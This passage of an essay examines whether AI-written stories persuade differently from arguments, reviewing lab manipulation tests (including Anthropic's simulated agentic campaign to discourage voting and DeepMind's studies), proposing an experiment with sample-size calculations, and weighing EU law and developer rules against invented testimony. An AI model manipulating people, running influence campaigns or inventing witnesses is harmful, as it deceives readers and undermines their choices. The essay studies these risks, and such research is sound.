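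A later study, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with debating champions, professional canvassers and ordinary people in 18,978 conversations. In the last experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at raising real money for Save the Children. Because the study compared persuaders rather than styles, it doesn't show how much the AI or the humans gained from telling stories.

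Google DeepMind tests for harmful manipulation, meaning influence that gets around a person's reasoning. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people. Some talked to a model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. The model changed opinions and actions more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than the previous Gemini model.

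*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and to decisions about money and health. An AI judge also searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and pressure to conform, but storytelling was not one of them. Participants gave their final opinions and decided whether to sign a petition or give up part of their bonus in the same session.

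OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tracks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected strongly to dropping persuasion as a category. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, but calls the company's approach exploratory and favours monitoring after release over testing beforehand. Monitoring might uncover a network of fake accounts, but it can't measure whether the stories they posted changed anyone's mind.

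Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced a test of whether a model can run a whole influence campaign by itself. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test, describes a simulated social media platform with moderation and other obstacles. In one of the two scenarios, the model tries to discourage people from voting. Anthropic uses a version of the model that has had less training in avoiding harm, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. The score depends on how many of 70 criteria the campaign meets, and no real person reads the posts.

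| Test | Stories as a condition | Real people | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, political conversations | Yes, one prompt of eight | Yes | After a month, first experiment only |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro report | No | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind, policy, money and health | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | No | No experiment, but monitoring of real use | No |
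| Anthropic, influence campaigns | No | No | No |

Other tests measure only whether a model will try to persuade, not how well it would do so. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request.

### Reasons for a separate test

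If preference training has made stories rare, a test that lets the model choose its own approach will mostly measure arguments. A campaign manager who asked the same model for a story would get something nobody had tested. OpenAI accepts a general version of this point, treating a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound because people may find better methods after release.

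Checks on accuracy and manipulation can also miss a harmful story. An AI could present Bernard Tully as a real resident with little effect on its accuracy score. Google DeepMind's judge might classify the van as an appeal to fear, but none of the eight techniques covers inventing a witness.

One result from Akbulut and colleagues suggests that testimony may deserve more attention. In their health experiments, the control group read invented focus-group reviews of two food supplements, while control groups in the other experiments read what looked like analysts' views or summaries of search results. The reviews were unusually persuasive, and the researchers suggest that people may have found them more appealing than the other formats. But the health experiments also differed in other ways, and a review is not necessarily a story.

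Timing could matter even more. In Graeber and colleagues' experiment on product reviews, a statistic persuaded people slightly more than a story at first, but much less a day later. A test that ended with the first answer, as most in the table do, would have ranked the statistic higher and missed the story's more lasting influence.

### Reasons against one

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much the model can change people's opinions, whatever method it uses. If a model shifts opinions by 10 points, the public faces much the same risk whether it uses statistics or family stories. On this view, testers should measure changes in what people think and do, without prescribing the model's style of persuasion.

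In Akbulut and colleagues' policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's messages contained a manipulative technique when its instructions asked for such techniques, compared with 8.8% when the instructions gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or actions, and conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to persuade people less. Counting stories in a model's answers could likewise mislead testers about how persuasive the model is.

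If stories work, good elicitation should also find them without a separate test. A tester can try many prompts, use a reward model to choose among the drafts, and keep whatever persuades best.

That is true only if the search includes good stories and measures the right outcome. Hackenburg and colleagues tried only one storytelling prompt. A search that scores opinions a few minutes after the message will also miss a story whose advantage appears a month later. These gaps are serious, but a tester could close them by adding several story prompts and a later follow-up to an ordinary test.

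Each extra category also requires testers to recruit more people or put fewer in each group, and more comparisons produce more false alarms. If a company ran independent tests comparing eight styles with an equally persuasive baseline, it would have about a 34% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference, which someone would then have to investigate.

There is also a case for spending the money outside the laboratory. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. One version quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this version had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects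 correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise argues that success in studies has not carried over to the real world. Attention may explain much of the gap, and stories might hold attention better than arguments. Kalla's results therefore make another laboratory comparison less useful but strengthen the case for a test in which people can stop reading.

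Linch (2026) notes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that persuasion also includes building relationships, holding attention and influencing what large groups take for granted. A story that people retell to their friends could have effects that no test of individual readers would detect. A permanent category for short persuasive stories would not help much in detecting those effects.

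The case for a permanent separate test is currently weak. There is a stronger case for improving ordinary tests and running one careful experiment to find out whether the improved tests would still miss anything.

### An experiment that could settle it

The experiment would randomly assign people to read one of six texts. For the speed limit, they might be:

| Group | Text |
|---|---|
| Argument | The case for a limit of 30, with injury and journey figures |
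| Fiction | A grandfather's near miss, openly labelled as invented |
| True story | A real resident's near miss, told with permission |
| Invented testimony | An invented near miss, presented as a real resident's account |
| Mixed | A short true story followed by an argument |
| Control | A text on an unrelated subject |

Apart from the control, the texts should be about the same length and make the same checkable claims about the policy. In the story, for example, a neighbour could tell Bernard Tully that injuries fell from 41 a year to 27 in the districts that lowered their limit. Otherwise, the argument might be more persuasive because it had more facts, and researchers would learn little about the effect of telling a story.

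Matching the number of facts may make the argument weaker than usual, because it can include only as many as a story can hold. The researchers should therefore also compare the most persuasive story and the most persuasive argument the model can write with no limit on facts. This comparison would show what a campaign could achieve, while the matched texts would show the effect of the form.

The three kinds of story should also be as similar as possible. Researchers could collect true accounts, then change the names and minor details to produce the invented versions. If invented testimony persuaded people more than the same story labelled as fiction, the difference would come from readers believing the story was true.

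Testing invented testimony raises an ethical problem because it involves deceiving participants. They would have to agree beforehand that the study might mislead them, and learn the truth before they left. A follow-up a month later could therefore measure only the effect that remained after the correction, so researchers couldn't compare this group directly with the others. The result would still be useful for showing how much invented testimony influences people after they learn it is false.

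People would read each text without a conversation interrupting it. A second experiment could test whether the results hold in conversation. Some participants in each group should be free to stop reading early and keep their fee, so that researchers can see whether stories hold people's attention better.

Everyone would rate the policy before and after reading. They would answer questions about transportation and counterarguing only after the second rating, because those questions might change their opinion. If the stories failed to persuade, the transportation scores would show whether anyone had been absorbed in them.

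After a month, participants would rate the policy again, read a short case against it, and give a final rating. The first of these ratings would measure how much of the original effect had lasted, and the second how much survived the rebuttal. The control group would read the rebuttal too, because it might change the views of people who had never read the original message.

The researchers could also test the effect of preference training by comparing stories and arguments from two versions of the same model, one saved just before that training and one just after.

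Different results would call for different changes:

- If stories and arguments had similar effects at every stage, ordinary tests would be enough.
- If stories fell behind at first but led after a month, every persuasion test should include a follow-up.
- If only invented testimony did better, testers should look for false witnesses, not for stories.
- If the model told persuasive stories only with special prompts, ordinary tests should include those prompts.

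A permanent test for stories would make sense if stories still had an advantage that these changes could not reveal, for example because people chose to read far more of them.

### How many people it would take

The number of participants needed depends mainly on how much people's final ratings vary and how small a difference the researchers want to detect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the difference between two prompts with about 2,230 people each had a standard error of about 0.47 points. The standard error equals the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of 2/n, where n is the number of people in each group, so the standard deviation is about 15.7 points after adjusting for people's earlier ratings.

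The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = 2 × spread² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / difference²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a difference of 1 point, the formula gives 2 × 15.7² × 2.8², or about 3,900 people in each group.

Halving the difference between stories and arguments quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, about 40% of the effect of conversations remained after a month. If the difference between stories and arguments shrank by the same proportion, a 1-point difference would become 0.4 points, and the experiment would need about 24,000 people in each group.

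| Difference right after reading | People per group, right after reading | People per group after a month, if 40% remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 24,000 |
| 2 points | 970 | 6,000 |
| 3 points | 430 | 2,700 |

Existing tests are far smaller. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro study had 421 people who talked to the model. If it had split them evenly between stories and arguments, and their ratings had the same standard deviation of 15.7 points, it could have reliably detected only gaps of about 4.3 points or more. Even a test comparing only stories, arguments and mixed texts would need 72,000 people to detect a gap of 0.4 points after a month, which is close to the number of people the AI Security Institute has studied in two years.

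But a gap that shrinks to 0.4 points is only a weak reason for a separate test. It matters more that the effects of stories may last longer than those of arguments. Suppose a story and an argument both move readers by 8 points, and after a month the story keeps 60% of its effect while the argument keeps 40%. The gap would grow from zero to 1.6 points, which a study could detect with about 1,500 people per group.

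A sensible plan would have 3,900 people per group complete the follow-up, enough to detect a 1-point gap at that stage. If 80% of participants came back, the researchers would need to recruit about 4,800 per group, or 24,000 for the five persuasive texts. The control group could be smaller, because the difference between a persuasive text and no persuasion is usually much larger than 1 point. Opinions may vary more after a month than straight after reading, so a small pilot should check the spread first.

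Comparing the two versions of the model would cost more, because detecting a 1-point change in the gap between stories and arguments would take about 7,700 people in each of four groups, or about 31,000 altogether. To save money, researchers could run this comparison only if the first stage found that stories had an advantage worth explaining.

Showing that stories make no difference also takes a large sample. An experiment with 200 people per group might find no significant gap simply because it was too small. Researchers would need about 4,200 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the true gap is under 1 point in either direction, assuming there is no gap.

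More readers can't make up for too few stories. If 3,900 people read the story about Bernard Tully and another 3,900 read one argument, the experiment would compare those two texts very precisely but reveal little about stories in general. Suppose the gap between stories and arguments varies across topics with a standard deviation of 3 points. That variation alone gives the average gap a standard error of about 0.95 points with 10 topics and 0.3 with 100. The researchers would do better to use 100 topics, each with its own set of texts and about 39 readers per text.

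The choice of country and topic matters too. Akbulut and colleagues found that results from India usually differed from those in the UK and the US, and that persuasion results on money did little to predict those on health. So an experiment on British policy would not show how well AI stories sell investments in India.

### Simulated participants

Using an AI model as a reader costs far less than using a person. Developers already use simulated users to see how a model behaves in long conversations. For the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind had one chatbot play a user making a decision while Gemini tried to influence it.

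Simulated users can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, Gemini used manipulative techniques more often with simulated users than with real people. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of user behave differently. If a simulated user is easier to lead or slower to change the subject, the model may also have more opportunity to tell a story than it would with an impatient person.

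Simulated changes of opinion are even less reliable. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 try to persuade people and asked for their opinion after each message. They compared the results with those from simulated participants. An AI judge rated how human the participant in each conversation seemed, including how their opinions changed, on a scale from 0 to 100. Real people averaged 80.0 and ordinary simulated participants 64.7.

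The researchers also built a better simulator. It keeps a small network of related beliefs, such as whether short videos harm attention and whether social media makes people stupid. A language model splits each message into claims and identifies the beliefs they support. The simulator then adjusts the strength of those beliefs, and a language model writes the reply. This version scored 81.3, about the same as real people, although the judge was an AI.

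The choice of simulator changed which AI models appeared most persuasive. This is a serious problem for comparing stories with arguments, because the result could depend on which software simulates the reader.

Even the better simulator seems poorly suited to stories. It works by finding claims in a message, but Bernard Tully's story leaves its main claim unstated. The language model would have to decide what the story implies and how strongly it supports a lower limit, which is much of what the experiment is supposed to find out. Moore and colleagues also gave each simulated participant a fixed weakness for logic, emotion or authority. A group with more participants swayed by emotion would probably favour stories, so the mix the researchers chose could determine the result.

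Of 84 real people in the study, 44 barely changed their opinion, while the other 40 changed a lot early on and then partly went back. A simulator would have to reproduce both patterns to predict who would be persuaded. To predict the effect after a month, it would also have to reproduce how people forget, but this study measured opinions only during and just after the conversation.

Simulated participants could still help researchers prepare. They could flag stories that are confusing, contain more claims than the matching argument, or reveal which side the researchers expect to win. They could also narrow 50 prompts to 10, if researchers also tried some of the rejected prompts on real people. If readers found those as persuasive as the selected ones, the simulated participants would be a poor guide to which stories to test fully.

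## Should story-based persuasion have its own rules?

Tests can show how persuasive a model's stories are, but lawmakers and AI companies still have to decide which uses to forbid. They could write rules specifically for stories, ban harmful manipulation in any form, or ban only deception, such as inventing a witness or hiding that an AI wrote the text.

### Three positions

The argument for special rules is that stories can lower people's resistance and make their persuasive purpose harder to notice. If readers have trouble guarding against that, a law could require a warning on every AI-written story meant to persuade. Neither the EU nor Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic has gone that far. The nearest precedent, the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", covered all persuasion. It appeared in the first edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should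 behave, as Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. A chatbot that followed this default would not argue for a lower speed limit or tell Bernard Tully's story to win support for one.

Rules against manipulation apply equally to stories and arguments. The test is whether the influence undermines a person's ability to choose, and whether harm follows. Google DeepMind takes roughly this approach. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) describes how the company distinguishes beneficial persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest, from harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices. Stories don't fit neatly into either category. A patient's account of an illness, for example, persuades largely through feeling but need not trick anyone.

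Rules against deception are the narrowest of the three. They would allow any story, as long as readers knew whether the events had happened and whether an AI was involved. They would have stopped the Zurich researchers' accounts from posing as a trauma counsellor, but would let a campaign tell a true story as movingly as it could.

EU law already bans manipulation and requires AI content to be labeled, so it is a good test of how much existing rules cover.

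### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans an AI practice as manipulative only if it meets four conditions:

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
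4. That decision causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the Act does not define most of these terms, much of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

The second condition would not cover most stories. The European Commission's examples of subliminal techniques are mostly images and sounds too brief or faint to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, so an emotional effect on readers does not by itself make a story illegal.

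But the Commission also expects persuasion to be open. The person should know about the attempt to influence them, and the AI system should explain its objectives and give accurate information. Many stories hide their purpose, which may be partly why they meet less resistance. An AI-written story that does this doesn't fit the Commission's description of persuasion well, even if every event in it happened.

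That alone would not make the story illegal, because the third and fourth conditions are demanding. The Commission requires a substantial loss of the ability to decide, and the average story is unlikely to cause one because it lowers resistance only slightly. Regulators normally consider the average person in the audience, but they can consider a particular individual when the message is personalised. A story written around one frightened patient's symptoms is therefore more likely to break the law than one printed in a newspaper.

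The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Regulators weigh how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bernard Tully's story would not cause nearly enough harm to count, even if the council passed him off as a real resident, because the likely effect on each driver is a journey 40 seconds longer.

A company can break this law without meaning to manipulate anyone. The Commission mentions in its guidelines that a model may learn manipulative techniques because they are common in its training data, or because they raise its scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters rewarded a model for inventing sympathetic witnesses, its developer could not defend itself by saying that nobody had told the model to invent them.

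A model that incidentally makes things up may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users and added suitable safeguards. This exemption is weaker for systems intended for or used in sensitive areas such as health and elections, where an invented witness could do the most damage.

Consumer law can cover some stories that Article 5 doesn't, because it applies to misleading practices by businesses and doesn't require significant harm. The EU's highest court has held that even accurate information can mislead consumers because of how a business presents it. A clinic that advertised with one patient's true but very unusual recovery might therefore break consumer law without breaking the AI Act. A political campaign's story would normally fall outside consumer law, because the campaign isn't selling anything.

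### Labels for AI-written text

Article 50 of the Act covers openness about AI, and its duties took effect on 2 August 2026. They differ according to who is responsible:

- Providers must design chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated text, images, audio and video, as FEDIL's *AI Act update* explains.
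- Organisations that publish deepfakes or AI-generated text on matters of public interest must disclose that AI was involved. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, advises them to decide in advance who is responsible for this and how the notice will look.

Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

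These duties would cover many persuasive stories but leave a large gap. The privacy software company Usercentrics points out that the duty to label published text exempts content that a person reviews before publication and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A campaign could have an AI write a hundred stories, ask a staff member to check them, and publish them under its own name with no visible label.

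Campaigns have a reason to use that exemption, because an AI label tends to make a story less absorbing. The machine-readable mark helps software recognise AI text, but it wouldn't replace a visible label for someone reading a printed leaflet.

A more basic problem is that readers can learn from the label who wrote a story, but not whether it happened. "Written with AI" could appear above a real patient's account or one the AI made up. Readers who assume AI stories are always invented would wrongly dismiss the real patient, and readers who assume AI only tidied the wording would believe in a patient who doesn't exist.

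EU rules on political advertising have a similar limit. The European Commission says political advertisers must explain how they target people online, including any use of AI. A voter could learn why they saw an advert about a struggling nurse without learning whether the nurse was real.

### Rules for the companies that build models

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that these companies must always assess.

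The code defines this risk as enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions. The distortion can come from persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, so the definition could cover stories, including true ones. A company assesses what its model makes possible, rather than any single story, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

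The code also requires developers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it would. If real campaigns put weeks of work into their storytelling prompts, a company that tried only one simple prompt would probably not meet this requirement. Regulators could therefore demand better tests of story-based persuasion without writing a separate rule for it.

Google DeepMind introduced its own threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind would then have to document why its safeguards were adequate before releasing the model to the public. The company calls the threshold exploratory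 and expects that it may change substantially.

The threshold covers changes that happen "over the course of interactions with the model". That includes a chatbot telling stories to a user, but not a campaign that asks for one story and prints it on a million leaflets, because the people who read the leaflets never interact with the model. A company that followed the wording closely could miss this use, even though leaflets are an obvious way to distribute a story.

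OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so the Model Spec now matters more for how its models try to influence people. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version built around five values. Two apply directly to stories. One, honesty and transparency, requires a model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The other, facilitating human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

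The passages on agency that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* allow a model to point out consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but not to treat its own guess about what they would eventually decide as their decision. A relevant true story could help someone reflect in this way, but not if it was chosen because it stops them from thinking of objections.

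In the Spec's red lines, which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged, OpenAI also promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. Neither restriction depends on whether the manipulation uses stories, so OpenAI would have to decide case by case whether a campaign's stories were manipulative or merely effective.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is more specific about emotion. The version published in January 2026 lets Claude appeal to people's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and forbids it to exploit psychological weaknesses. This would allow a sad story about a real danger but not one that exaggerates the danger. The honesty rules cover only Claude's sincere assertions, so they don't rule out fiction or persuasive writing that a user requests. If a user asked for a leaflet quoting an invented patient, Claude would have to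 judge the request mainly by the harm the leaflet might do.

### One vaccine story in three versions

Suppose a health agency asks an AI to write a leaflet encouraging older people to have the shingles vaccine. (The agency and the patient are invented.)

> Ines Calder put off the shingles vaccine for two winters. In March a rash appeared along her ribs, and for eleven weeks she could not bear a shirt against it. Her sister booked her own vaccine appointment while sitting beside Ines's bed.

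The agency could print these three sentences with a note that Ines Calder is fictional. It could print them as the account of a real Ms Calder, who has read the leaflet and agreed to it. Or it could describe her as "a local patient" although no such person exists.

The table shows how the rules would probably apply. The last row covers a different leaflet, in which a campaign against the vaccine invents a patient and claims the injection disabled her.

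| Version | EU ban on manipulation | EU label for AI-written text | A rule against invented witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction with a label | Unlikely to apply | May apply, unless a person reviewed the text | Allows it |
| True account | Unlikely to apply | Applies, unless a person reviewed the text | Allows it |
| Invented patient, for the vaccine | Unlikely to apply | Applies, unless a person reviewed the text | Forbids it |
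| Invented patient, against the vaccine | May apply | Applies, unless a person reviewed the text | Forbids it |

The agency's invented patient and the campaign's invented patient are the same kind of lie, but the EU's ban treats them differently because the harm they could cause differs. Somebody who has a recommended vaccine after reading about a fictitious patient has probably come to no harm, while somebody who refuses it may become seriously ill. The Commission likewise places a stop-smoking chatbot that influences users subliminally outside the ban, because it is unlikely to do them significant harm.

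A supporter of the manipulation approach could say that this is the right result, because the law should concentrate on serious harm and the agency's lie may save lives. But the agency has given readers false evidence about what happens to people like them. If a journalist finds out that Ines Calder doesn't exist, readers may doubt the agency's true stories too, and perhaps its figures. A rule against invented witnesses would forbid both leaflets without requiring a regulator to decide whose cause was good.

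The same rule would miss two other problems. One is fiction that makes a rare danger seem common. The campaign could label its disabled patient as fictional and still leave readers with an exaggerated fear of the injection. The other is a misleading collection of true stories. If a side effect occurs in 1 in 100,000 people and a country vaccinates 5 million, about 50 people will have it. A campaign could publish all 50 accounts without a false sentence, and readers would reasonably conclude that the side effect was common.

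These cases are the best argument for keeping a ban on manipulation alongside any rule against deception. They don't require a special rule for stories, because a campaign can mislead people in the same way with selected statistics. An easier remedy would be to expect health campaigns that tell one person's story to print next to it how often the same thing happens.

A special rule for stories would cover every version of the leaflet. It would require the same warning on Ms Calder's true account and the fictitious patient's account, although only the fictitious one deceives anyone.

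### Objections from free expression

Fiction has strong legal protection in most democracies, and much of it aims to change people's minds. A law that made authors who write with AI declare their persuasive purpose would cover many political novels written that way. OpenAI also emphasized intellectual freedom in an earlier update to its Model Spec, saying that AI should help people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions".

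This objection is serious against rules for stories as such, but weaker against the EU's current law. The European Commission accepts that the AI Act must respect the EU's fundamental rights, and says regulators should interpret the Act's bans narrowly, partly because breaking them carries the highest fines. The Act also lets makers of a deepfake that is part of an evidently fictional or artistic work disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

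A rule against invented witnesses wouldn't apply to novelists, because they don't claim that their characters exist. Courts in the United States could still strike it down, because the Constitution protects some lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received a military medal, which is quite close to falsely claiming to have survived an illness. The decision left fraud laws in place, so an American rule would be safer if it covered only lies told to obtain money or something else of value. It would then cover a charity that raised funds with a made-up patient, but probably not an anonymous account that used one to argue about health policy.

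Developers have more freedom than governments here. A company can stop its model from inventing testimony for political campaigns without making it illegal for people to write it themselves. But a campaign could switch to an open model and remove any such restriction.

### Stories that do good

Stories also help people, so a rule that made them harder to use would do some harm. Television dramas have carried messages about contraception to audiences who might have avoided a leaflet, and canvassers who exchanged personal stories with voters reduced exclusionary attitudes toward immigrants. Organisations that work on reconciliation after a conflict may also rely on stories, since hearing what happened to someone on the other side may achieve what an argument can't. A small charity would find it harder than a large company to pay a lawyer to check every AI-assisted account.

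The benefits don't depend on presenting fiction as fact. If a fiction label makes as little difference on a health leaflet as it did in Green and Brock's experiments, the agency would lose little by admitting that Ines Calder is fictional. But the students in those experiments read full stories by human authors, so a three-sentence testimonial from an AI may depend more on readers believing it. If it does, readers are responding partly to evidence that doesn't exist, which strengthens the case for the label.

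Labelling a story as fiction is also different from labelling it as AI-written. A health agency may reasonably worry that naming AI as the author will put readers off a true story that a patient told and checked. A notice such as "Ms Calder told us this story, and we used AI to help write it" would be fairer to her and more useful to readers than a label that mentions only AI.

### Defining a story in law

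Any rule for stories must define what a story is. Even students trained by Nabhani and colleagues often disagreed about which online comments were stories. If half of the comments were stories, two students with their level of agreement would disagree on 30% of all the comments. That much disagreement is tolerable in research, where scholars can rate how story-like a text is, but not in law, where every publisher needs a yes or no answer.

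Publishers could also avoid the rule easily. A campaign could remove the sequence of events and keep the sympathetic person, as in "Ines Calder, 67, wishes she had been vaccinated." Under a strict definition this is not a story, although it still presents her as a witness. A definition broad enough to include it would probably also cover most news reports and many adverts.

Manipulation is also hard to define. The Commission takes many pages to explain it, and most decisions still depend on the facts of each case. But regulators have experience with similar questions from consumer law, such as whether a practice would mislead an average consumer.

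An invented witness is easier to recognise, because a regulator can ask whether the person exists and whether the main events happened to them. A publisher could keep a signed consent form as proof. Changing names would be acceptable if the publisher disclosed it, as newspapers already do for people who want privacy. Composite characters are a harder case, because if an agency combined five real patients into one Ines Calder, every detail would be true of somebody, but nobody would have lived through all of it. Readers would need to be told that too, and "based on several patients" would be enough.
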